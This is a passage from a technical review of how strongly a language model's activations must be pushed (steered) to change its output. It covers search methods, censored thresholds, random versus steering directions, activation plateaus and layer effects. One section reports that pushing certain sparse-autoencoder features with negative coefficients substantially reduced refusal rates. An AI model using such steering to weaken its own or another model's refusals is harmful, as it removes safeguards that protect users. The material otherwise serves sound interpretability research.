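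Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, and *p* is 0.8. The first test, at 4, gives text that stays on topic, which suggests a higher threshold. The probability that the threshold is above 4 is now 80%, and the median moves to 5.5. If the text goes off topic at 5.5, the median moves back to 4.56. There is still a 32% probability that the threshold is below 4, although ordinary bisection would have ruled out that range after the first test. *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018) notes that the median or mean of the final distribution serves as the estimate.

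A constant *p* is unrealistic because results close to the threshold are correct only slightly more than half the time. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) gives an update rule in which *p* depends on the tested point. Another remedy is to average several runs at each length.

Averaging is especially important for a threshold like the one in McKenzie and colleagues' study, where most replies either stayed largely on topic or derailed completely. If every reply scored either 85 or 5, the average would be 30 when 31% of replies scored 85. At that push strength, 69% of single runs would make the push look too strong when it wasn't. A search based on single runs would settle where half the replies scored 85 and the average was 45.

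#### Recovery in the middle of an answer

The threshold also depends on which part of the reply the judge scores. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while pushing it towards the topic of body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the push continued throughout. This reply would count as a flip if the criterion used the first attempt, but might not if it used the final answer.

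The researchers call such recovery endogenous steering resistance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved its score in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without a push, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 replies. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any gradual return to the topic.

If every successful restart added 75 points, as in the example, recovery in 3.8% of replies would raise the average final score by about 3 points. But when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%, which would add about 11 points. The instruction barely changed first-attempt scores, so it could raise a threshold based on final answers while leaving one based on first attempts almost the same. Recovery was also most common at pushes just below the threshold, where a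 search runs many of its tests.

A restart doesn't show that the model detected the push, because reading off-topic text can be enough to trigger one. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unpushed model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the pushed model on the same prompts. With the push still active, continuations scored 54.5 on average after the model's own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage and 8.7 with no preceding text. The on-topic context seems to explain only about half of the improvement.

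### Thresholds for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to push along individual features to make models refuse more requests.

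Their threshold was the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points over 100 safety-related prompts. They tested coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 and did not bisect, so a recorded threshold of 5 means the first crossing probably lies between 3 and 5. If none was enough, the threshold was censored, meaning they knew only that it exceeded 20.

| Model | Layer (depth) | Features | Censored | Median of the rest |
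|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 (77%) | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 (85%) | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 (48%) | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 (86%) | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (47%) | 300 | 0% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 (72%) | 300 | 0% | 5 |

Censoring increased with depth in both Gemma models. At layer 24 of the smaller model, so much of the text broke down that the researchers excluded the results. They attribute the breakdown to the length of the activations, about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, which they say scales the force of a given coefficient. Their formula for the push doesn't include that factor, so it is unclear how comparable the coefficients are between layers.

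At a coefficient of −20, the censored features at layer 36 substantially reduced refusal rates. Khan and colleagues measured thresholds only for positive coefficients, so this effect doesn't appear in the table.

#### What counted as a coherent refusal

The coherence filter removed replies with fewer than five tokens, replies that repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, and replies to which the unsteered model assigned very low probability (a perplexity above *e*⁵, about 148). At layer 20 it removed about 24% of replies. A filter like this can make steering appear to have an effect when it has none. If a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts and the filter removes 24 broken replies, none of them refusals, the refusal rate rises from 40% to 53% with no additional refusals. Comparing the steered and unsteered runs only on prompts whose replies pass the filter avoids this problem.

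The study identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In a check of 160 replies, this method found only 57.5% of the refusals, though nearly everything it labelled a refusal was one. If it missed the same share at every coefficient, a measured rise of 10 points would require a real rise of about 17, so the recorded thresholds are probably too high. Raising the criterion from a 5-point rise to a 20-point rise also increased the share of censored features from 3% to 30% for a larger dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

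#### Predicting which features need a strong push

Khan and colleagues also tried to predict thresholds without running the model. For each feature, they calculated neighbour density, the average cosine between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in denser neighbourhoods tended to have lower thresholds. The rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where it was −0.546 among the 73 uncensored features. One likely reason is that pushing the activation along one feature's direction also moves it along similar directions, some of which promote refusal too.

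The correlation was weaker in most other conditions, and neighbour density was almost useless for predicting a threshold's size, as opposed to its rank. The correlation also depended heavily on whether censored features were included. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.512 without them and −0.222 with them.

### How irregular the response can be

The most irregular responses come from running a language model in an unusual way. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model at each step instead of having it choose a token. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new vector replaced the last one. Depending on the temperature and the steering strength, the model either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, so that tiny differences between two runs grew at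 each step.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B at one temperature, Jones found a series of narrow ranges of steering strength, each with its own repeating text. Their centres were at 7.79%, 7.17%, 6.78% and 6.56% of a typical activation's length, and further ranges got closer together as they approached 6.28%. A finer grid would therefore keep revealing new changes in that region, and no single threshold could describe them. The repeated text also depended on the starting vector. At one setting, the model repeated "The existence" from one start and "is it" from another.

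Jones concludes that experimenters who steer such feedback loops should not assume that the response changes smoothly with steering strength. He did not test this in ordinary text generation, where the context grows with every token, so for most threshold searches his result is only a reason to scan steering strengths carefully.

He also reports that, under ordinary greedy decoding, the largest push that kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 percentage points was 1% of the activation's length. If the running example had the same limit, even its worst-case push of 4% would exceed it. A coherence check may miss this kind of damage, because a wrong product can appear in a fluent sentence. An unrelated skill is therefore worth testing at the threshold as well.

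### Summarising censored thresholds

A search over many prompts will usually leave some thresholds censored. Excluding them biases the average, just as excluding failed searches does. Replacing them with the largest push tested makes the average depend on where the experimenter stopped.

Khan and colleagues' results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B illustrate the problem, and the same arithmetic applies to prompts. Of 100 features, 23 had a threshold of 2, 39 a threshold of 3, 25 a threshold of 5 and one a threshold of 10. The other 12 were censored. The mean is 3.39 without the censored features and 5.38 if each of them counts as 20. The median over all 100 is 3 regardless, because it depends only on the order of the thresholds and fewer than half are censored. At layer 36 of the larger model, where 46% were censored, the median over all features can't be lower than 5 and may be higher.

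The share of prompts that have flipped by each length is more informative than any single average. In the example, the share is 23% at a coefficient of 2, 62% at 3, 87% at 5, and 88% at both 10 and 20. The experimenter can then compare two models at the same length in the same unit, even if one of them was also tested at greater lengths.

The calculation changes if the longest usable push differs between prompts, for example because some texts become incoherent early. Suppose three prompts flip at 2, 4 and 8, a fourth breaks down at 3 without flipping, and a fifth has not flipped at 20. The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, counts each prompt until it flips or can no longer be tested. At 2, one of five prompts flips, which leaves 80% unflipped. At 4, one of the three remaining prompts flips, which leaves 80% × 2/3 = 53%. At 8, one of the last two flips, which leaves 27%. The estimated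 median is therefore 8, compared with 4 if the two prompts that did not flip are left out.

This method assumes that the prompts that drop out would have flipped at about the same lengths as those that remain. That may be false when prompts drop out because the text becomes incoherent, since a prompt that is sensitive to the push may be likely to both flip and become incoherent at a short length. It is safer to report how many prompts have flipped, stayed the same or become incoherent at each length.

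## How the direction of the push changes the number

An activation has thousands of coordinates, and moving it in nearly any direction changes the answer gap far more slowly than moving it in the worst-case direction. In the linear case, the threshold along a direction is the causal margin divided by the absolute value of the cosine between that direction and the gradient. We can use this to estimate how much longer a random push or a steering vector has to be than the shortest push.

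### Why random pushes have to be so long

Take a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point anywhere in *d* dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. Now rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The cosine between the random vector and the gradient is then the vector's first coordinate, which has a root-mean-square value of 1/√*d*. Putting this typical cosine into the formula gives

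**threshold along a random direction ≈ √*d* × M.**

The running example has a margin of 4, an activation of length 100 and 4,096 dimensions.

| Direction | Size of cosine with the gradient | Linear threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 4 |
| A steering vector | 0.2 | 20 |
| Best combination of 41 random directions | 0.1 | 40 |
| One random direction | 1/64 | 256 |

A cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 times the typical value for a random direction and would almost never occur by chance.

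Thresholds along random directions also vary widely. The cosines follow roughly a normal distribution around zero, so half of them are within 0.67/64 of zero and the median threshold is about 380. Some are so close to zero that the average threshold is infinite in theory. Only about 1% of random directions would flip the answer with a push shorter than the activation.

A push of length 256 is too large for the linear estimate to be reliable. A push that long at right angles to the activation would rotate the activation by 69° and increase its length to 275, so the later layers would mostly be processing the random vector.

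*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √*d* rule for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved decision boundaries and to searches that combine several random directions. With *m* random directions, the shortest push that changes the label is about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the worst-case push. If *m* is 1% of *d*, it is only about ten times as long.

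The extension requires a nearly flat boundary. For a single random direction, a ball with a radius of at least 5*d* times the margin must be able to touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. In the running example, that radius is about 82,000, or 820 times the length of the activation. The rule may still hold when the boundary curves more than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

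Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, using random subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. The average threshold was within 10% of the prediction in every case. They gave only an example picture for a single random direction, with no averages, so the evidence for the full factor of √*d* is weaker.

### Activation plateaus

A language model's response to a push is often far from linear. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took GPT-2 small's activations at the last token of ten-token texts, just before the second layer, and rotated them towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities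 began to change immediately. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, unlike the artificial vectors.

A rotation of 40° moves an activation by 68% of its length. *Latent Undertow* reports an average angle of 34.6° between the activations of different prompts. The two studies used different setups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a random push can be longer than the distance between the activations of two ordinary prompts and still have little effect.

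Heimersheim and Mendel also found that smaller pushes were enough to change the output when they pointed towards another real activation rather than a random vector. They called such directions sensitive. In their explanation, a push towards a real activation changes a limited number of the features the model uses, whereas a random push spreads a little noise over all of them.

Much of this second result came from the choice of baseline. A push from an activation **h** toward another activation **h′** follows **h′** − **h**, so it removes part of **h** as well as adding part of **h′**. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by pushing along the difference between two other activations. In their averages over about 2 million tokens at layer 6, it made little difference whether those two activations were real or were random vectors with a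 realistic covariance. Both kinds of push still changed the output more than a push in a uniformly random direction. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report that he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

Plateaus may also depend on more than which features are present. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder features and matched some statistics of real activations, but the artificial ones had no plateaus.

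### Testing for feature-specific error correction

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others. According to one theory, networks computing in superposition must suppress this interference while still responding to real features. If so, a model should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally long push spread over several.

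Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 by an angle α:

**new activation = cos α × h + sin α × |h| × u,**

where **u** has length 1 and is at right angles to **h**. The activation's length stays the same, and a given angle leaves the same amount of the original activation whatever the direction. This avoids the baseline problem in the GPT-2 work.

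They measured the response as the distance between the rotated and original runs at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 five-token web texts, which they call anchors. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The plateau-breaking angle therefore marks a change inside the model, and the model's answer does not have to flip there.

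#### From angles to an exponent

The test compares two directions with mixtures of them. A mixture gives one direction a weight of cos φ and the other a weight of sin φ, so φ = 45° is an even mixture. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, the model of the response predicts that the angle α for a mixture satisfies

**(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^*p* + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^*p* = 1.**

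This equation describes a superellipse. At *p* = 2 it is a circle, and a mixture needs the same rotation to break the plateau as either direction alone. As *p* grows, the curve bulges outwards towards a square, so mixtures need a larger rotation.

For the directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the best fit was *p* = 2.40. Suppose that the two directions have equal thresholds. An even mixture then has to satisfy 2 × (sin α / (√2 sin α₁))^*p* = 1, which gives

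**sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) × sin α₁.**

At *p* = 2.40 the factor is 1.06, so the mixture needs about 6% more. It would need 12% more at *p* = 3, and 41% more if each direction had a completely independent threshold.

The study compared six kinds of direction. The 33 contrastive directions are steering vectors, each built from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 general concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The MELBO directions come from a search for pushes that change a later layer as much as possible. Principal components are the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. Random differences use the same averaging as contrastive directions, but with unrelated pairs of texts. The last column below applies the formula to the mean exponent.

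| Kind of direction | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |

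Random differences are the most demanding control, because they have the covariance of real activations but no common concept. Their exponent was close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't explain the result for contrastive directions.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and many other variations, including pushes that didn't preserve length, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

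The same test on a small artificial network, whose features were known exactly, gave exponents between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Contrastive directions are probably imperfect estimates of a model's features, so the exponent for the features themselves may be higher than 2.3.

Because the fit divides out each direction's own threshold, the exponent measures only how a mixture compares with the two directions in it, not how sensitive the model is to either one. That sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions when the response was the divergence of the output. For measuring a causal margin, the choice of direction therefore matters much more than the 6% penalty for mixing two of them.

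### Do these results require error correction?

A commenter in the discussion of the GPT-2 report argued that both original findings would follow from two simpler assumptions, neither of which involves superposition or error correction. The first is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, so its output shouldn't change much between similar inputs, which have nearby activations. The second is that later layers read information along particular directions. A random push is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it hardly changes what the layers read, while a push along one of them changes it a lot.

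Heimersheim agreed that the experiments couldn't show superposition, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the network suppresses small pushes. The distance between the pushed and unpushed runs also stayed small in the late layers, so the suppression happened inside the network and not only in the conversion to probabilities. He thought some form of error correction was still needed, though not necessarily the one in the theory.

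The 2026 exponents narrow the disagreement. If later layers respond linearly to the activation, the squared response is a sum of squared linear terms. This gives *p* = 2 for every kind of direction, and the response grows from the start of the push, with no plateau. An exponent above 2 therefore requires a nonlinear response that favours particular directions. According to the theory, *p* = 2 could never be enough under superposition, because a quadratic response in *d* dimensions can favour at most *d* independent directions and the model has more than *d* features.

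However, a nonlinear response can have causes other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training, or that later layers may tend to return activations to the region that ordinary text occupies. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with high exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. So a high exponent is weak evidence that a single direction is a feature, even though the averages separate the groups well.

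### Why the same steering vector helps one prompt and hurts another

A steering vector is fixed, but the gradient of the answer gap differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose three prompts each have a worst-case margin of 4, and the cosines between the steering vector and their worst-case directions are 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1. The first prompt's answer flips at a push of 20 and the second's at 80. Pushing along the vector makes the third prompt's current answer more secure, and that answer flips only at a push of 40 in the opposite direction.

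Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found many prompts like the third. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes. On average, steering raised the gap in favour of the target answer, but it lowered it for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

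Steering tended to work better when the training differences agreed with each other, and when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun and colleagues also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats. The vectors worked about equally well, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors that point in very different directions can have similar effects if they share the small component along the gradient that moves the answer. For example, if two vectors each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine between them is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

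A vector may partly encode things unrelated to the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which spurious biases accounted for a substantial part of the steering effect on individual prompts. For instance, if the desired answer is usually option A in the training examples, the vector may partly encode the letter A. It would then help on prompts where A is the desired answer and hurt on the others.

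#### Predicting how well a direction will work

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a simple predictor of the steering effect on six models and 38 datasets. The predictor is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations used to compute that vector. Its correlation with the steering effect was 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the predictor had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and that direction.

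This supports the view that steering fails when the vector points the wrong way. But the researchers measured the steering effect per unit of the coefficient, which favours longer stored vectors. The vector's length also appears in the predictor, so part of the correlation may come from length instead of direction. A comparison with all vectors scaled to the same length would show whether it does.

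*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests another predictor, which applies the output matrix directly to activations at intermediate layers and records how often the correct answer ranks first. Across 24 concepts, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Continents scored high and were easy to steer, while number parity (odd or even) scored close to zero and hardly responded to steering. Near the output, the gradient of the answer gap is almost a difference between two rows of the output matrix, so a concept that lines up with those rows should need a shorter push. Billa tested only one-token answers, and the method may work less well for behaviours that unfold over a whole reply.

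#### Directions taken from the prompt itself

A direction built for one prompt can do much better than a general one. Hu and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but wrongly after a rewording. They pushed the reworded run towards the original run at one attention component near the end of the network, which corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers. Random pushes of the same length corrected none in 108 attempts.

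They then repeated the test with the answer options in different orders, which gave 37 wrong answers. The prompt's own direction corrected 16 of them (43%). Directions taken from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts (7%), and random directions succeeded in none of 148, so the useful direction contained more than the letter of the right answer. An earlier version of the intervention had shown no clear benefit across a full set of questions, and the researchers changed their rule before testing it on new ones. The result therefore applies to a narrow kind of failure.

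The effect of a push also depends on the layer where it is applied. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that choosing the best layer for each prompt, instead of using one fixed layer, increased the steering effect by 55% on average.

### Which directions to report

A threshold along one direction is hard to interpret without others from the same prompts, site and unit. A useful set contains:

- **The worst-case direction** found by a search, as a reference for the others.
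- **The steering vector of interest, with both signs.** The study should give the share of prompts on which the vector moves the gap the wrong way, because an average threshold hides them.
- **A second vector for the same concept**, built from different examples or another prompt format, to show how much the threshold depends on the training data.
- **Differences between unrelated activations**, averaged over as many pairs as the steering vector. These have a realistic covariance but no common concept.
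- **Uniformly random directions**, which make the result comparable with the √*d* rule.

The random controls have to meet the same flip criterion as the steering vector. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, between 40% and 72% of random pushes visibly changed the text, depending on the layer, but none produced the assistant behaviour that pushes along certain features did. Someone who counted any change in the text as a flip would have credited those features with an effect that random vectors often have too.

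The random group also has to be large. Only about 1% of random directions flip the running example within the length of the activation, so a sample of 20 would probably include none that do. As with censored thresholds, the median or the share of directions that cause a flip within each length is a better summary than the mean.

Dividing the worst-case threshold by the threshold along another direction tests the linear account. In the running example, the steering vector's cosine with the gradient is 0.2, so the ratio should be 4/20 = 0.2. If the steering vector's measured threshold is 40 instead of 20, the ratio is 0.1, and either the response is curved or the worst-case search ended in a direction different from the initial gradient.

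## How the layer and token position change the number

The gradient of the answer gap depends on the layer and token position as well as the prompt, so a margin measured at layer 10 can differ greatly from one measured at layer 25 of the same model. Part of the difference arises because activation norms grow with depth, which makes an intervention of the same length a smaller relative change at a later layer. The rest depends on how the remaining layers respond to the intervention and how much of the information that determines the answer is at the chosen token position.

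### Why later activations are longer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If *n* layers each add a vector of length 1 in unrelated directions, the squared lengths add up, so the total has a length of about √*n*, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives. Later layers then have to add longer vectors to have the same influence, which makes the stream grow even faster. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), addition makes the stream longer unless the layers' contributions systematically oppose it.

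Activation length grows more in some models than in others. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers analysed. If the margin had the same raw length at each of those layers in Qwen, its share of the activation's length would be 4.4 times smaller at the last layer than at the first.

### Carrying the gradient back to an earlier layer

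The chain rule separates this effect of the unit from the effect of the intervening layers. A layer that adds *F*(**h**) to the activation **h** turns a small push **d** into **d** + **F′d**, where **F′** is the matrix of the layer's derivatives. Its Jacobian is therefore **J** = **I** + **F′**, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes. A push made after layer *k* of an *n*-layer network passes through every later Jacobian before it reaches the final activation. Its effect on the answer gap is the dot product of the result with the final gradient **w**ₙ. Moving the matrices to the other side of that dot product gives the gradient at the earlier site:

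**wₖ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ Jₖ₊₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ wₙ.**

The answer gap *g* is the same at every layer because it is measured on the run without a push. The linear margin after layer *k* is *g*/|**w**ₖ|, so it varies between layers only with the gradient's length, |**w**ₖ|. We call |**w**ₖ|/|**w**ₙ| the gain. If the later layers didn't respond to the push, every Jacobian would be the identity matrix, the gain would be 1, and the margin would have the same raw length at every layer.

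Suppose the running example is from the last layer, where the activation has length 100 and the margin is 4, or 4% of that length. At an earlier layer, the activation has length 25.

| Gain | Gradient at the earlier layer | Margin at the earlier layer | Share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2% |

An early push is shorter than a late one whenever the gain is above 1. It is also smaller relative to the activation's length only if the gain exceeds the factor by which the activation grows between the two layers, which is 4 here. With a gain of 2, the early push is half as long as the late one but twice as large relative to the activation.

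Whether a push grows depends on how each layer responds to it. A layer adds its response **F′d** to the push **d**, so the squared length of the push becomes |**d**|² + |**F′d**|² + 2**d**·**F′d**. If every layer adds a response 0.3 times as long as the push and at right angles to it, the push grows by 4.4% per layer and by a factor of 3.6 over 30 layers. If every layer cancels a tenth of the push, only 4% remains after 30 layers. Growth helps flip the answer only if some of it lies along the gradient.

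Normalisation also weakens the response at later layers. A push of 4 changes the normalised input to the next layer about a quarter as much when the activation has length 100 as when it has length 25. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the overall effect as the product of such damping factors and the layers' amplifying factors. It treats the size of this effect in trained models as an open empirical question.

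### Measurements of growth and damping

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved activations in the 24-layer model Pythia-410M by 5 units, roughly 20% to 30% of their length, by either rotating them in random directions or rescaling them. At layer 15, the rotated run was 35.9 units from the original and the rescaled run was 12.7 units away. By the last layer, these distances had grown to 123.8 and 38.9 units.

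These numbers overstate how much a single push grows, because the experiment repeated the push at every token position and at each layer from 8 to 15. After the last push, the distances grew by similar factors, 3.4 for rotation and 3.1 for rescaling, so most of the difference between the two arose while the experiment was still applying pushes.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) instead found that the disturbance was damped. Its component along the injected vector shrank exponentially over later layers, and the cosine between the disturbed and original activations returned towards 1. The two results are compatible, because a disturbance can fade along its original direction while growing along others. The cosine can also rise just because the rest of the residual stream grows in norm. The paper partly attributes the failure of late injections to this damping, but early injections pass through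 more layers and should be damped more. Its other explanation, that too few layers remain to process a late injection, is more convincing.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that how well activations recover from a change depends on the layer where it is made. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations for one sentence to points on a grid and tracked their path through later layers. The activations returned closest to their normal path after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and recovered worst after changes at layers 0 and 31. Layer 31 is the last layer, so hardly any computation remained to correct the change. The intervention was drastic because the grid covered only the two directions in which activations vary most, and moving an activation onto it discarded everything else in the original.

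When a prompt is reworded, a difference that appears in an early layer has more layers in which to grow. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compared intermediate layers' predictions before and after edits to a prompt that preserved its meaning. In Mistral-7B, the predictions first diverged at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. This correlation doesn't establish that early divergence causes flips, because a more disruptive edit could cause both.

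Hu and colleagues also found that the growth of the displacement through the network helps predict flips. Combining the answer gap with the displacement's size halfway through the network and its growth by the final layer raised the AUROC of their predictions from 0.869 to 0.907. But measuring that growth requires running the reworded prompt through the final layer, and by then the answer is already known.

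### Stable regions and the origin of plateaus

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) extended the early work on GPT-2's plateaus to Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They drew a straight line between two prompts' last-token activations after the first layer, patched 50 evenly spaced points from that line into the first prompt's run, and measured how far the final activation moved.

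Two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". As the patched activation moved from one prompt's value to the other's, the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. The logit gap between the two prompts' top answers changed in a similar way. For two prompts that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost steadily. The researchers concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts probably share a region.

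On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, and in untrained networks the curve was nearly a straight line. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. In Qwen2-1.5B, patching after layer 7 gave a smoother curve than patching after layer 1, though the jump remained.

In 2025, researchers studied the origin of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between two prompts' activations at one layer and recorded the activations at every later layer. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the interpolation layer and the recording layer, although early layers sharpened the jump more than late ones did.

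They then held parts of the network at their average output over the whole interpolation. Holding the attention blocks fixed changed the curves only slightly, but holding the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) fixed removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original. They propose that MLPs respond weakly to changes near the two real activations and strongly to changes in between, so each layer moves intermediate points towards the nearer end. The MLPs' derivatives peaked at the jump, which supports this explanation. The experiments used only one older model. They also varied only the last token's activation, so attention may matter more when an intervention changes other positions too.

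An invented example shows what this does to a margin. Suppose *t* is the share of the distance from one prompt's activation to the other's, and each layer turns *t* into 3*t*² − 2*t*³. A point at 0.5 stays there, while a point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04. If the answer flips when the final value passes 0.5 and the activation starts at 0.1, the true distance to the flip is 0.4, however many layers remain. The linear formula gives 0.87 with one layer remaining, 5.6 with two and 410 with three. On a plateau, the formula's error can therefore grow very quickly with the number of remaining layers.

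### Two layer sweeps

*Steering the Language Axis* tested how the choice of layer affects switching the output language in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, it found the direction that best separated two languages. A steering strength of 1 moved the activation along that direction by the average distance between the languages, so the strength is roughly a multiple of the natural difference between them.

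In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, the best layer for switching languages depended on the language pair and the direction of the switch. Switching from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and poorly around layer 12. Switching from Chinese to English worked over a wider range of layers. At layer 18, an intervention strength of 2 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.3%. Switching from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

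For one English prompt, steering at strength 3 left the reply in English at layer 12 but produced Chinese at layer 17. At layer 24, a strength of 0.5 was enough to produce Chinese. These points come from a coarse grid, so they only roughly bound the thresholds. Many successful pushes were small relative to the activation's length, and larger ones more often garbled the text. In Granite-4.1-8B, strong steering produced especially large relative changes in the later layers.

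Steering at late layers can also produce false flips. In all 20 combinations of model and switch that the study tested at full depth, strong enough steering at late layers made the output repetitive or otherwise broken, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network. A criterion that only counts Chinese characters would record a loop of repeated Chinese text as a successful switch.

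In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) studied a direction that makes a reasoning model stop thinking sooner. They built it by subtracting activations from before the model settled on its answer from activations afterwards. They tested it on 64 maths problems at four of the 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, measuring the size of each push as a percentage of the average activation length. Without a push, the model used a median of 4,746 thinking tokens and got 72% of the problems right.

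| Layer | Tokens, 10% push | Accuracy, 10% push | Tokens, 25% push | Accuracy, 25% push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 981 | 14% | 27 | 0% |
| 12 | 3,685 | 28% | 8,192 | 2% |
| 18 | 3,256 | 56% | 18 | 12% |
| 24 | 4,619 | 72% | 3,180 | 61% |

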